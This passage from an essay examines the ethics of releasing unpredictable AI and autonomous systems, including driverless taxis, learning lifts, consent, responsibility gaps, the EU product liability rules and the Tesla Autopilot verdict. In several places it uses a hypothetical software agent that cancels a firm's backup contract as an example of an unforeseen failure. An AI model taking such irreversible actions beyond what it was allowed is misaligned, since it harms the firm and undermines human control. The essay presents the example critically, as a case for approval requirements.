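At least one company in that race has chosen to delay its work. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, the head of the AI developer Anthropic, calls for legislation to slow the most advanced AI. He also announces that Anthropic has postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (passage reproduced in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft, and no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January, according to the Associated Press report *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, published by WSOC-TV.

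Amodei takes the benefits argument seriously. In an earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) recalls a father who died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and predicts that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If that is right, six weeks could matter to many patients. Amodei still concludes that addressing the risks requires more time, but rejects a full pause, partly because authoritarian states might get ahead.

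*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates from its model that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because research continues while pretraining is delayed. Lifland suspects the true figure is slightly higher. The group expects a larger effect from requiring a company to wait before using each new model for AI research. Waiting 14 days each time would postpone full automation of that research by about two weeks, and waiting 60 to 90 days would postpone it by about two months.

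Lifland means this as a criticism, but the number also bears on the cost of caution. If a six-week delay holds back dangerous capabilities by two or three days, it probably doesn't hold back medical ones by much more, and the security and alignment teams still get their six weeks. The trade between safety and benefits may often be far milder than "every month of delay costs lives" suggests. (It depends on what waits. Stopping the research as well would cost more and also gain more.)

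Outsiders can't easily check any of this. One commenter under StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might simply have finished pretraining one group of models and be moving on to later training stages, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that a whistleblower would probably expose a false claim this public.

Amodei's case for continuing rests on the belief that AI can be built safely, with a promise to stop if Anthropic ever came to think otherwise. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi makes the more basic objection that Amodei does not explain why he believes this, or how the company would notice that it was wrong, and asks for a much better safety case. The new car company's 80% has the same gap. A developer can be sincere about the benefits, open about the dangers and willing to give up six weeks without showing why the benefits are likely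 to outweigh the harm.

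## Consent and deployment as an experiment on the public

A company that can't show that its system's benefits outweigh the harm could tell the people at risk what it can't predict and let them decide for themselves. Adults may risk their own lives by climbing mountains or riding motorcycles, so it seems disrespectful to forbid them a driverless taxi because the evidence for its safety is thin. On this argument, people who know about a system's unpredictability and use it anyway have accepted the risk, so the company owes them less assurance than it owes anyone else.

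American law applies this reasoning to private spaceflight. A company may carry paying passengers on a rocket that the government has not certified as safe for them, provided it tells them so and they consent in writing. The company still needs a launch licence, which protects people on the ground, because the passengers' consent covers only themselves.

### Four people at risk

The closest equivalent to a space passenger is someone who taps "accept" in a driverless-taxi app. That person has a real choice, since they could take a bus instead, but the tap shows only that the terms appeared on their screen. Menon and Alexander, in *A safety-case approach to the ethics of autonomous vehicles*, point out that informed consent requires an accurate perception of the risk, and that perceptions vary across society. They expect that the people most inclined to think driverless cars are safer than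 human drivers will bear more of the risk, because those people have less economic power.

Even if a passenger understands the terms, her consent can't justify every kind of weaker assurance. She might accept a higher risk, or less confidence that the car meets its risk limit. But she can't sensibly accept less independent review, because she relies on the company's figures to decide, and without an outside check she has to trust the company that they are accurate. She also can't consent on behalf of the cyclist in the next lane.

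A patient in a drug trial takes a drug on less evidence than regulators require for general sale, and in exchange gets much stronger protection while taking it. The patient also usually gets a much better explanation than the public gets of a deployed system, but consent is only part of what makes the trial acceptable. *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (van de Poel, 2015) compares three codes for experiments on people: the Nuremberg Code, the Declaration of Helsinki and the American Common Rule. Together they contain about thirty requirements, few of which concern consent. For example, researchers must monitor the risks, be able to stop the experiment, get an ethics committee's approval, compensate anyone they harm and have no other way to get the knowledge. Under the Declaration of Helsinki, the physician remains responsible for the patient's health even after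 the patient has consented.

When an employer installs a robot arm with a learned vision system beside a factory worker, she may understand its behavior better than its makers do. But if she would lose her job for refusing to work next to it, her signed consent mainly shows that she needs the wages. A better test of consent is whether a colleague who refused would keep the same job and pay. *Assessing the artificially intelligent workplace* argues that the uncertainties van de Poel describes arise in workplaces as much as elsewhere, and applies the same ethical framework there.

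Nobody asked the pedestrian to consent to the risk. The company can't require everyone's consent, because any one person could then block deployment. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, gives the examples of driving a car and heating a house with coal, which both slightly endanger other people. If everyone endangered had to agree, the result would be "a society of stalemates". Any justification for exposing the pedestrian to the risk must therefore come from something other than her consent.

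### Consenting to failures that nobody can describe

Van de Poel argues that the information a rational person would need to consent to a new technology may not exist. In medicine, by contrast, people usually know at least the possible effects, even if the probabilities are uncertain. A patient can learn, for example, that a drug may cause nausea or, rarely, liver failure.

People sometimes agree to things that nobody can fully specify. A firm could give a software agent a £500 budget and no other permissions, and accept in advance whatever it does with the money. The firm doesn't need to list every possible outcome, because it knows the most it can lose. If the agent can also cancel contracts, the loss has no clear limit and the firm cannot know what it is accepting.

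A passenger in a driverless taxi knows that the worst that can happen is her death. She may not care much whether the cause is a misread road sign or something nobody has thought of, but she does care how likely she is to die. The company can't state that probability with much confidence while its testers are still finding new kinds of failure. If it quotes a chance of one in a million that leaves out the undiscovered kinds, she has agreed to a smaller risk than the one she is taking.

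The company could instead tell her that nobody knows the figure. She can still agree, as a test pilot might, and her consent seems valid if she understands how little the company knows and can easily refuse. But few people want to take an unknown risk for a taxi ride. Most passengers presumably assume that somebody competent has checked the car, in which case their consent depends on the assurance it was supposed to replace.

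### Exchanging risks for mutual advantage

One way to justify imposing a risk on people without their consent is to choose the option with the least expected harm. Hansson tests this with a gas leak in a chemical factory. The manager can send in a repairman, who has a 90% chance of dying, or release the gas, which gives each of 10,000 neighbours a one in 1,000 chance of dying. The expected number of deaths is 0.9 if the repairman goes and 10 if he doesn't. Hansson holds that a rational manager may still refuse to send him, because sending him would be unfair to him and infringe his rights.

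A strict right against all risk would go too far, since it would forbid driving. But a rights theory can't easily ignore small probabilities either. Hansson cites the philosopher Robert Nozick, who noted that a tradition in which stealing a penny violates someone's rights has no principled way to set a probability below which risks don't count.

Hansson proposes that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk, but that this right can be overridden only if the exposure is part of an equitable system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. Two drivers in the same town, for example, endanger each other, but each also gets to travel.

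Suppose a woman who never takes taxis has a 20 in a million chance each year of being killed by a car. Driverless taxis then replace a tenth of the traffic. If they are half as dangerous as the cars they replace, her risk falls to 19 in a million, and she benefits without ever riding in one. If they are twice as dangerous, it rises to 22 in a million, and she bears more risk for other people's convenience. So the company needs safety evidence before it can say that she benefits.

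The main difficulty is deciding what the "system" includes. If it includes all of modern life, a resident also benefits from hospitals and cheap food, so almost any risk would count as acceptable. If each technology has to benefit each person separately, one resident who gains nothing from it can again veto its launch.

### Each person's prospects

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon's version of contractualism holds that an action is right if it follows a principle that no individual could reasonably reject. On this view, small benefits to many people can't add up to outweigh a grave loss to one. This creates a problem for any large transport system, because it will almost certainly kill somebody, and that person seems to have a very strong objection.

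Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, replies that we should compare people's prospects before the decision, rather than what eventually happens to them. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, explains the reply with Frick's own example, in which a virus will kill a million children unless they receive one of these vaccines:

- Vaccine 1 saves every child's life, but the virus still permanently paralyses one of each child's legs.
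- Vaccine 2 gives each child a 99.9% chance of full protection and a 0.1% chance of no protection at all.
- Vaccine 3 fully protects 999,000 children but does nothing for 1,000 whom doctors can already name.

About 1,000 children die with either vaccine 2 or vaccine 3. Someone who looks only at the worst individual outcome will choose vaccine 1, since losing the use of a leg is better than dying. But suppose that for one child, Ann, full health is worth 10, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0. Vaccine 1 is then worth 8 to her and vaccine 2 is worth 9.99. A guardian who cared only about Ann would choose vaccine 2, and so would every other child's guardian. Judged by each child's prospects, vaccine 3 is the worst of the three, because the named children have no chance of survival.

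By this reasoning, a company may launch its taxis if doing so improves everyone's prospects. The earlier company thought its cars would probably halve deaths but might double them. If it is 80% confident of the better result, the woman who never takes taxis can expect a risk of 19.6 in a million, slightly below her present 20. At 60% confidence the figure is 20.2, and she has reason to object. Weaker evidence can therefore remove the justification for exposing her, even if the cars turn out to be safe. A good average is also not enough if the engineers know that their detector often misses wheelchair users, because those people are then in the position of the named children.

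Rüger objects that Frick's view makes too much depend on ignorance. Suppose doctors have tested all the children to see whom vaccine 3 can help, but a computer failure has erased the names of the 1,000 whom it can't. Each child now has the same prospects as with vaccine 2, so Frick's view allows vaccine 3. Yet the same children will die as if the names had been kept, and losing a file hardly seems enough to make that acceptable.

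The objection matters for learned components because a company that never checks which pedestrians its detector misses could find its launch easier to justify than one that does. Frick partly answers it by allowing the vaccine in a similar case when identifying the children would cost more than anyone can reasonably be expected to spend. By the same standard, a company can't benefit from ignorance that an affordable test would remove. Rüger's objection still stands where no affordable test exists.

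In another of Rüger's examples, a villain holds 26 hostages in separate boxes. An onlooker must choose whether one of them dies or the other 25 suffer a minor but permanent disfigurement. If everyone can see who would die, contractualists save that person. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage has a 1 in 26 chance of being the one who would die. If a disfigured life is worth 9.5 out of 10, each hostage's prospects are worth 9.62 if one dies and 9.52 if 25 are disfigured. Frick's view then permits letting one person die to spare the others a minor harm, which is the sort of trade contractualism was meant to rule out. A taxi fleet that drives slightly faster makes a similar trade, because it saves everyone a few minutes but causes a few deaths. But every town that sets its speed limit above walking pace also makes this kind of trade, and most people accept that.

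Frick also concedes a limit to the theory. Suppose a mine's owners can either rescue one trapped miner or use the money to cut the risk of death for future miners from 3% to 1%. With 100 future miners, Frick would rescue the trapped one, although the safety work would save two lives on average. With 1,000 future miners it would save 20, and Frick accepts that the theory must then be supplemented with principles that count total lives. Rüger would instead judge by outcomes and their likelihood, but must also explain how a society can permit an airline that will eventually have a fatal crash.

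### The comparison with vaccination

Real vaccination is a more useful precedent than Frick's imaginary virus. Menon and Alexander observe that compulsory programmes reduce total deaths but harm a small number of vulnerable people. This is a risk transfer, which lowers risk for some people and raises it for others. People can also benefit without taking part. *Victims, vectors and villains* (Jamrozik, Handfield and Selgelid, 2016) notes that widespread immunity protects infants and others who can't be safely or effectively vaccinated. A pedestrian may similarly benefit from other people's safer taxis.

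But a vaccine's side effects fall on the person who receives it, whereas a taxi can injure someone who never chose to ride. Vaccines also normally go through trials with volunteers before any government requires them. Vaccination is therefore a good precedent for imposing a small risk once strong evidence shows it is worthwhile, but not for collecting that evidence from people who never volunteered.

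### Technology as a social experiment

In their textbook *Ethics in Engineering*, first published in 1983, Mike Martin and Roland Schinzinger described engineering as a form of social experimentation. They thought the people affected should give informed consent, as in medicine. Where engineers can't identify those people individually, Martin and Schinzinger would accept consent on their behalf from a group representing people with similar interests and exposure, provided the company spreads the relevant information widely and in understandable form.

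Van de Poel doubts that group consent works. If the group has to be unanimous, each member again has a veto. If a majority is enough, it is unclear whether the process still counts as informed consent. A group also can't give informed consent when nobody has the relevant information.

Van de Poel keeps the idea of an experiment but replaces the consent requirement with a broader set of conditions. A technology counts as experimental if people have too little experience of using it to judge its risks and benefits. A new bridge of a familiar design is not experimental. Nuclear power stations have run for more than fifty years, but storing their waste for up to 10,000 years is still an experiment. By this definition, Waymo's taxis are no longer very experimental when it comes to the risk of ordinary injuries in the cities where they have driven most, but they are still experimental when it comes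 to the risk of deaths or to driving in winters with heavy snow.

The case for experimenting comes from a dilemma described by David Collingridge. A society can still change a technology early on, when it doesn't know the effects, but the technology may be too entrenched to change by the time they are clear. Small, reversible steps let people learn about the effects while they can still change the technology.

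### One city's launch

Suppose a company wants to run 100 driverless taxis in a city of half a million people. The cars have a good record elsewhere, but this city has trams, and the company openly says it doesn't know how the cars will behave around them. The table applies van de Poel's sixteen conditions to this invented launch.

| Condition | What it could require here |
|---|---|
| 1. No other reasonable way to learn about the risks and benefits | Test around trams in simulation, on a closed track and with safety drivers first |
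| 2. Monitoring, with respect for privacy | Record near misses with trams, and blur the faces of passers-by |
| 3. Ability and willingness to adapt or stop | Be able to halt every car within minutes, and publish what would trigger this |
| 4. Containment of risks | Keep to low speeds and avoid the busiest tram junctions |
| 5. Deliberate scaling up | Run 10 cars, then 30, then 100, with a review before each step |
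| 6. Flexibility, without lock-in | Give the company no exclusive contract |
| 7. No loss of resilience | Keep the night buses, and make sure ambulances can get past a stalled car |
| 8. Reasonable expectation of social benefit | Give grounds to expect fewer injuries or better transport |
| 9. Clear responsibilities | Name the people who monitor, evaluate and order a stop |
| 10. Informed subjects | Mark the cars and publish their known failures |
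| 11. Approval by democratically legitimate bodies | Obtain a public decision from the council or regulator |
| 12. Influence for those exposed | Let residents help set the routes and the criteria for stopping |
| 13. Ability to withdraw | Let passengers end a trip, and keep some streets free of the cars |
| 14. Protection for vulnerable people | Test detection of children and wheelchair users separately |
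| 15. Fair distribution of hazards and benefits | Serve the poorer districts that the cars drive through |
| 16. Reversible harm, or compensation | Pay injured people without a long court case |

Because the company admits it has no reliable figure for collisions with trams, it has to test, contain the risk, watch for trouble and expand slowly. With a reliable figure, it could skip some of the testing and might not need to avoid the junctions. A company that cites its ignorance as a reason for less assurance therefore misreads this view. The view lets the company release the cars before it knows everything, but only if these protections are in place.

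Van de Poel regards each condition as an obligation that stronger moral reasons can override, rather than as an item on a checklist. The condition that people can withdraw from the experiment is the hardest to satisfy with driverless taxis. Passengers can stop using the taxis, but residents can avoid them only by staying away from the streets where they drive. Keeping some streets free of the taxis helps a little, but residents may still need to use other streets, for example to reach their doctor.

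### Who approves the experiment?

Approval by a democratic body replaces individual consent, so it matters which body decides. In August 2023, a California state regulator allowed Cruise and Waymo to run paid driverless taxis throughout San Francisco at all hours, despite objections from city officials. The state could claim to represent all Californians, but the city represented most of the people who would encounter the cars. Van de Poel includes the conditions on influence, withdrawal and fairness partly to prevent a majority from sacrificing a minority.

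Many experiments get no ethical review. In *Towards a research ethics of real-world experimentation with emerging technology*, Mollen (2024) notes that universities and publicly funded researchers usually have to follow research-ethics rules when they study people, while private companies testing technology in public often do not. Mollen finds no difference between the two kinds of research that would justify this. It also means that a university working with a company can avoid review by leaving the tests that would need approval to the company. A road regulator may still check whether an autonomous vehicle is safe, but that is a narrower question than whether it is fair to test it on local residents.

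### Can anyone stop it?

Kroes (2015), in *Experiments on Socio-Technical Systems*, denies that introducing a technology into society is an experiment in the sense used in the natural and social sciences. Such an introduction is hard to control, whereas scientists can usually end an experiment. *The Need for Governance by Experimentation*, which discusses biofuels, likewise takes the word "experiment" to imply that people can cancel or adjust the project or withdraw from it. Calling a launch an experiment when they can't do so makes it sound more careful than it is.

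Suppose a software fault injures one person for every 100,000 km driven, each taxi drives 200 km a day, and the company takes three days to notice the fault and stop the fleet. The expected number of injuries is 0.06 with 10 taxis and 24 with 4,000. The company can reduce the harm by keeping the fleet small or reacting faster, but a city that has come to depend on the taxis may hesitate to stop them.

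The company can switch off its own cars, but a developer that lets anyone download the weights of the model behind a software agent can withdraw only its own service. The downloaded copies will keep running. Gradual release then offers little protection, because the first public step can't be undone. *Editors' Overview* describes Viola Schiaffonati's distinction between control that relies on anticipation and control exercised after a technology has entered society. A developer that gives up the second kind has to rely more on anticipation, so it needs more evidence before release.

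*What is the Point of Thinking of New Technologies as Social Experiments?* (2017) criticises three possible motivations for van de Poel's view. One reason to doubt the view is that calling a launch of self-driving cars an experiment doesn't settle whether the city should allow it. But the label still prompts the city to ask who is monitoring the cars and who can stop them, which a council might forget to ask about a product it regards as finished.

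### Ethics assurance cases

Engineers can record these judgements in the same form as a safety case. Menon and Alexander begin by noting that several designs may all reduce total risk as low as reasonably practicable but distribute it differently. A more sensitive detector misses fewer pedestrians but brakes more often for objects that aren't there, which puts the people in the car behind at risk. Choosing the detector's sensitivity is therefore partly an ethical decision, even if the engineers never discuss it as one.

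Menon and Alexander ask developers to state the principle behind such a choice and translate it into one or more of ten "risk profiles". For example, developers using "fairness in outcome" tackle the highest individual risks first, while those using "fairness in improvement" aim to reduce every risk by a similar amount. In the assurance case, developers then argue that the chosen ethics suit the place where the car will operate, that the design follows the profile, that the car behaves as designed, and that they will deal with any later conflicts.

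The method doesn't require any particular ethical position. A developer may even record that it wants fewer minor collisions to protect its reputation. Menon and Alexander allow this deliberately, so that the case shows the developer's real motives, including unattractive ones. The developer must still justify those motives against local law and social norms, and Menon and Alexander expect a selfish justification to be comparatively weak.

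In *A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (2022), Porter, Habli and colleagues build more of the ethics into the assurance argument. The argument's top claim is that nobody affected could reasonably reject the decision to deploy the system, which is close to Scanlon's test. Separate arguments cover the benefits, the risk of unjustified harm and the limits on people's autonomy, and an argument about justice then covers how all three are distributed. Where people can't give informed consent themselves, Porter and colleagues think it acceptable for trustworthy regulators to give it for them.

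One claim in the justice argument is that no group bears only risk. For the city with the trams, the company might start from these entries:

| Group | Benefit | Remaining risk | Control over exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passengers | Cheaper travel | Injury in a crash | Can refuse or end a trip |
| Pedestrians | Safer streets, if the cars are safer than human drivers | Being hit | Regulator consents for them |
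| Wheelchair users | None, because the cars have no ramps | Being hit, at an unknown rate | Regulator consents for them |
| Human taxi drivers | None | Lost income, and being hit | None |

The claim fails for wheelchair users and taxi drivers. The company could buy cars with ramps and measure how often its detector misses wheelchairs. It could also pay to retrain the drivers. Porter and colleagues suggest this form of compensation, and their working assumption is that deploying the system would not be ethically acceptable if the company can't remove the problem.

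The pedestrians' entry is less secure than it looks, because pedestrians benefit only if the cars are safer, and the support for that comes from the safety case. Porter and colleagues quote Hansson's warning that "real risks cannot be traded for hypothetical benefits". If the company weakens the safety case, it may no longer be able to claim the benefit. Pedestrians would then become another group that bears only risk, and the ethics argument could fail as well.

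Even a carefully completed table doesn't show how much retraining is enough, or whether a small gain in safety compensates a pedestrian for a risk she never chose. Porter and colleagues want affected groups, or representatives they trust, to work through such questions with a multidisciplinary team until nobody has to make an unpalatable compromise. They recommend including an independent participant, such as an ethicist, to stop the most powerful from dominating. But someone still has to decide who speaks for the pedestrians and when an objection is unreasonable. Porter and colleagues also leave open how far the list of affected people should extend, for instance to the workers who label the training images or to future generations. If nobody has imagined a kind of failure, the company can't enter it under "remaining risk", and the people it would harm may not appear in the table.

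## Whether acknowledgement excuses or aggravates

Suppose a system injures somebody through a kind of failure that nobody had listed. The company may reply that it had warned it couldn't predict everything. This warning could count in its favour, since nobody can prevent a failure they have no way of foreseeing. It could also count against the company, because it knew there was a danger and released the system anyway.

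### The responsibility gap

Philosophers usually set two conditions for blame, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018). The person must have had enough control over the action, and her state of knowledge must make it fair to hold her accountable for it and its consequences. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) argues that the makers and users of learning machines often meet neither condition.

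An operating manual normally describes what a machine will do, which gives the operator control over it and therefore responsibility for it. Someone who burns down his house with an ordinary candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because no one expects a candle to explode. Nobody can write a manual that describes what a machine will do if the machine keeps learning.

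In one of Matthias's examples, a lift system that learns an office building's traffic patterns leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since installation. Matthias concludes that nobody can fairly be blamed. Society must either give up such machines, which Matthias thinks unrealistic, or accept a responsibility gap. Matthias adds in a footnote that the manufacturer might still be responsible for selling the lifts if the manual did not properly advertise their dangers. Matthias treats this as a separate point, but it suggests that an open acknowledgement would clear the manufacturer.

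The argument is strongest for machines that learn in service. If a network's weights are frozen, its maker can at least test the same function that customers will use. Even with the lift, a few lines of ordinary code could override the learned program and send a lift to anyone who has waited five minutes. The manufacturer could have limited the wait without predicting the lift's behaviour, so an inability to predict doesn't prove a lack of control.

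Ignorance does not always excuse people either. Porter, Habli and colleagues (2018), in *The Moral Responsibility Gap and the Increasing Autonomy of Systems*, accept that autonomy reduces engineers' control over what a system does and their understanding of how it does it. But they hold that people can be blameworthy if they take too little care to find out whether their actions will cause harm.

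### Blame for the release

The usual reply to Matthias is that somebody chose to release the machine. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) compares this choice to that of a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure and injures a cyclist. He could not control the car during the seizure, but he is responsible for the injury because he knew a seizure was possible and decided to drive. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) makes the same point about a commander whose autonomous weapon kills the wrong person. The commander could have left the weapon switched off, and knew that it might make mistakes when acting on its own.

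If the comparison holds, acknowledging the danger is no excuse. A driver who says he told everyone about his seizures only proves that he knew about them.

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* names the user, including the occupant of a self-driving car, as the most obvious culprit. That is plausible for a commander but not for a taxi passenger, who knows far less than the company and can't change how the car drives. If responsibility depends on knowledge and choice, most of it belongs to the company.

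Matthias could reply that the choice isn't really free, because modern societies need learning machines for tasks that simpler programs can't handle. That may be true of society as a whole, but no company is forced to sell a particular lift.

### Particular harms and harms in general

The driver with epilepsy knows roughly what could go wrong, whereas a developer may not. How much this matters depends on what the developer fails to foresee.

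The vision network's developer knows its miss rate but not which pedestrians it will miss. Porter (2021), in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, counts harms within a known error rate as foreseen, even though nobody wants them. Matthias objects that a statistic doesn't help settle who is responsible, because it can't guarantee against errors. But Matthias asks for too much foresight. Someone who drops bricks from a roof into a busy street doesn't know whom they will hit, and nobody would accept that as an excuse.

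Unforeseen kinds of failure are harder to judge. The developer of the agent that cancelled a firm's backup contract had no idea that it might do so, but could have known that the agent would fail in some unforeseen way. If one session in 1,000 brings a kind of failure that testers have never seen, an agent that runs 10,000 sessions a day will produce about ten such failures daily.

This general knowledge is enough to require general precautions. The developer can restrict the agent's permissions, cap its spending, and make it wait for a person's approval before doing anything irreversible. These precautions work against failures that nobody has imagined, and the approval requirement would probably have saved the backup contract. General knowledge doesn't require precautions that only someone who had thought of the specific failure would take. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*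 concedes that a gap may remain where the consequences are unforeseeable. If so, the gap covers only the harms that sensible general precautions would not have prevented.

### Negligence and recklessness

A negligent person fails to notice or guard against a risk that a reasonable person would have dealt with, while a reckless person knows of the risk and takes it without a good enough reason. Most people consider recklessness worse. *Tracing the Epistemic Condition* describes its author's earlier argument that either negligence or recklessness can explain why somebody who lacks control is still responsible. The driver with epilepsy, for instance, may be reckless when he sets off.

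An acknowledgement is evidence that the company knew about the risk, but doesn't show whether the company had a good enough reason to take it.

| | Adequate precautions | Inadequate precautions |
|---|---|---|
| The company never considered the unpredictability | Lucky | Negligent, if it should have considered it |
| The company knew and told people | Not to blame for the release | Reckless, but honest |
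| The company knew and kept quiet | To blame for its silence | Reckless and deceptive |

A reckless company that admits its system is unpredictable is being honest, but it remains reckless until it takes better precautions. Sometimes the admission is itself a precaution, as with the warning to take over where the street lights end.

Under Porter's stricter standard, people who deploy an autonomous system are to blame for unforeseen harm unless the purpose of using it justified the risk. In one example, a woman lets her self-driving car take her to the supermarket. Striped tree shadows delay its detection of a child, and it hits him. If she used the system only for convenience, she may be to blame even though nobody was negligent. This seems too strict, because driving there herself would also have put children at risk, possibly more. Porter replies that being hurt by a machine that no one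 fully controls is a different kind of harm, but the child's parents would surely prefer the lower risk.

### What defenders of the gap can reply

Defenders of the gap can say that blaming a company for a release isn't the same as blaming it for a death. Suppose two companies release identical taxis with equally poor precautions, and only one company's taxis kill somebody. If their wrong was the release, both are equally to blame, and nobody is to blame for the death itself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility*, Michael Zimmerman denies that consequences, even foreseen ones, make a person more blameworthy than the wrong decision alone. Most people probably disagree, and would blame the driver with epilepsy for the cyclist's injury as well as for setting off.

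The gap is more convincing when everyone has behaved well. Porter imagines a care home with a robot that helps residents to stand, developed with physical therapists to make sure it was safe. A resident called Tom expresses his preferences in an unusual way while a lawnmower is running outside, and the robot wrenches his shoulders. Nobody foresaw that combination, and the robot served a good purpose. It seems unfair to blame anyone, but it also seems wrong that nobody should answer for Tom's injury. *Responsibility Gaps* defines a gap as this sort of mismatch, in which leading theories can assign less responsibility than intuitively seems due.

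Porter argues that people can be answerable without being blameworthy. Those who designed, approved and used the robot must explain and justify their decisions to Tom, even if their explanation clears them of blame. Nyholm, Lang and Blumenthal-Barby accept that opaque medical AI creates gaps in responsibility, and propose that the people involved voluntarily take on some responsibility for things they aren't strictly to blame for. *A Moral Bind?* (2023) describes a similar proposal by Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard for autonomous weapons. Armed forces could use such a weapon only if a person had accepted responsibility in advance for actions that nobody could have predicted.

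Under these proposals, acknowledging that a system's behaviour can't be fully predicted becomes a promise to answer for whatever it does. The promise is worthless unless the person making it can stop the release and pay for the harm, so a junior officer who signs the form would just be a scapegoat.

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* suggests that a remaining responsibility gap would probably not matter much. We hold people responsible partly to prevent further harm, which an engineer can often do by repairing the system, and partly to affirm the victim's worth, which a ritual such as a funeral can do. But engineers also need a reason to look for the next fault before it injures someone, and neither a repair nor a ritual would cover Tom's medical bills.

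### Why warnings rank below safe design

Courts have to decide who pays even when it is unclear who is to blame. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) explains that regulators assign responsibility on the assumption that people can predict risks and therefore control them. Legal responsibility for a machine's failure depends on what was foreseeable and what precautions people took. If that were the only basis for liability, an unforeseeable failure would leave a liability gap, in which nobody has to compensate the victim.

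Engineers deal with known dangers in a settled order. Under ISO 12100, the international standard for machine safety, designers should remove a hazard by design if they can, then guard against what remains, and only then warn people about the rest. A guard over a saw blade protects everyone who uses the saw, while a warning label protects only those who read it, remember it and obey it at the right moment, and bystanders never see it. If half of the users read the label and half of those follow it, three-quarters of users are no safer than before.

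American law has moved in the same direction. In 1965 the American Law Institute, a private body whose summaries of the law influence many courts, took the view that a product is not defective if it is safe when people follow its warning. In 1998 it concluded instead that a warning is not enough if it leaves much of the risk in place and the company could reasonably design that risk out. Not every state has adopted the later version.

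The "design" of a learned component includes the protections around the network, such as limits on where a car may drive. If a company warns users about a weakness that such a limit would have contained, the warning may show that the company knew which limit the system needed.

### The EU Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) applies to products, including software, placed on the market after 8 December 2026. An injured person must prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them, but not that anyone was at fault. Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how any ability to keep learning after sale affects the product.

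Directives also contain recitals, numbered paragraphs that explain the articles but don't bind courts in the same way. According to recital 31 of the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), the same law as Parliament and the Council adopted it, a manufacturer can't make a defective product safe by warning about it, or escape liability "simply by listing all conceivable side effects". According to recital 32, a manufacturer who gives a product "the ability to develop unexpected behaviour" should "remain liable for behaviour that causes harm".

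Matthias describes a robot pet that teaches itself to gallop because this saves battery power, then runs into a small child. He wonders whether anybody can justly be held responsible. Under the directive, the child's family would have a strong claim. The public can expect a toy not to learn behaviour that injures children, and a notice on the box that it may behave unpredictably would not change that. Article 15 also prevents the manufacturer from excluding its liability in the contract of sale, so clicking "I agree" would not remove the buyer's claim, even if the click counted as consent.

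The directive provides no remedy for other victims. It covers death, injury, property damage and data loss, but only for private individuals and not where the property or data are for professional use. The executive who missed his meeting and the firm whose agent cancelled its backup contract would get nothing under it, and would have to rely on contracts or other national laws.

### Can a maker who announced the unpredictability use the defence?

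Under Article 11(1)(e), a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that, given the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge, nobody could have discovered the defect. This seems to be a legal version of Matthias's argument. Whether this defence helps a manufacturer who announced the unpredictability depends on what counts as the defect.

The defect might be the particular flaw, such as the robot's tendency to gallop. A general statement that the robot may surprise people doesn't reveal that flaw, so the manufacturer can still try the defence. But under recital 52, the test is the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, not just what the company itself knew. If leaving ten robots in furnished rooms for a month would have revealed the galloping, the defence fails.

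Alternatively, the defect might be the robot's capacity to develop dangerous habits. The announcement would then show that the manufacturer had already discovered it, and the defence would fail for every harmful surprise. Recital 32 supports this reading, but it concerns how to judge whether a product is defective, not the defences. Article 11(2) also weighs against it. It removes a different defence, that the defect arose after sale, for software within the manufacturer's control, but keeps the defence for undiscoverable defects. If legislators had wanted to deny that defence to everyone who sells learning products, they could have done so there.

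So a manufacturer who announced the unpredictability can probably still use the defence for a particular flaw that no feasible test would have found. No court has yet ruled on this. Individual countries can withdraw the defence for specific types of product, or keep existing rules that do so.

It also matters when somebody could have discovered the flaw. A manufacturer retains control of a product while it can send updates, and Recital 52 refers to the state of knowledge throughout that period. Suppose a researcher publishes the galloping problem six months after the robots go on sale, and a robot injures a child two months later. On this reading of the recital, the manufacturer can't defend itself by saying that nobody knew about the problem at launch.

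A specific admission is more damaging than a general one. A company that writes "we have not tested the robot near small children" has identified a test it could have run. But the legal standard is objective, so the company would have lost the defence even if it had written nothing.

### The verdict against Tesla

In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using its Autopilot driver-assistance system. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the SUV, and injured Dillon Angulo.

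In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal Autopilot crash. Tesla had argued that the driver was entirely at fault, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2025). The $243 million Tesla must pay consists of about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026.

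Business groups supporting Tesla's appeal stress in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) that Tesla had given drivers extensive warnings about what Autopilot could and couldn't do. The plaintiffs said that the warnings were inadequate and that the car lacked three features:

- a block on using Autopilot on roads such as the one where the crash happened
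- a camera to check that the driver was paying attention
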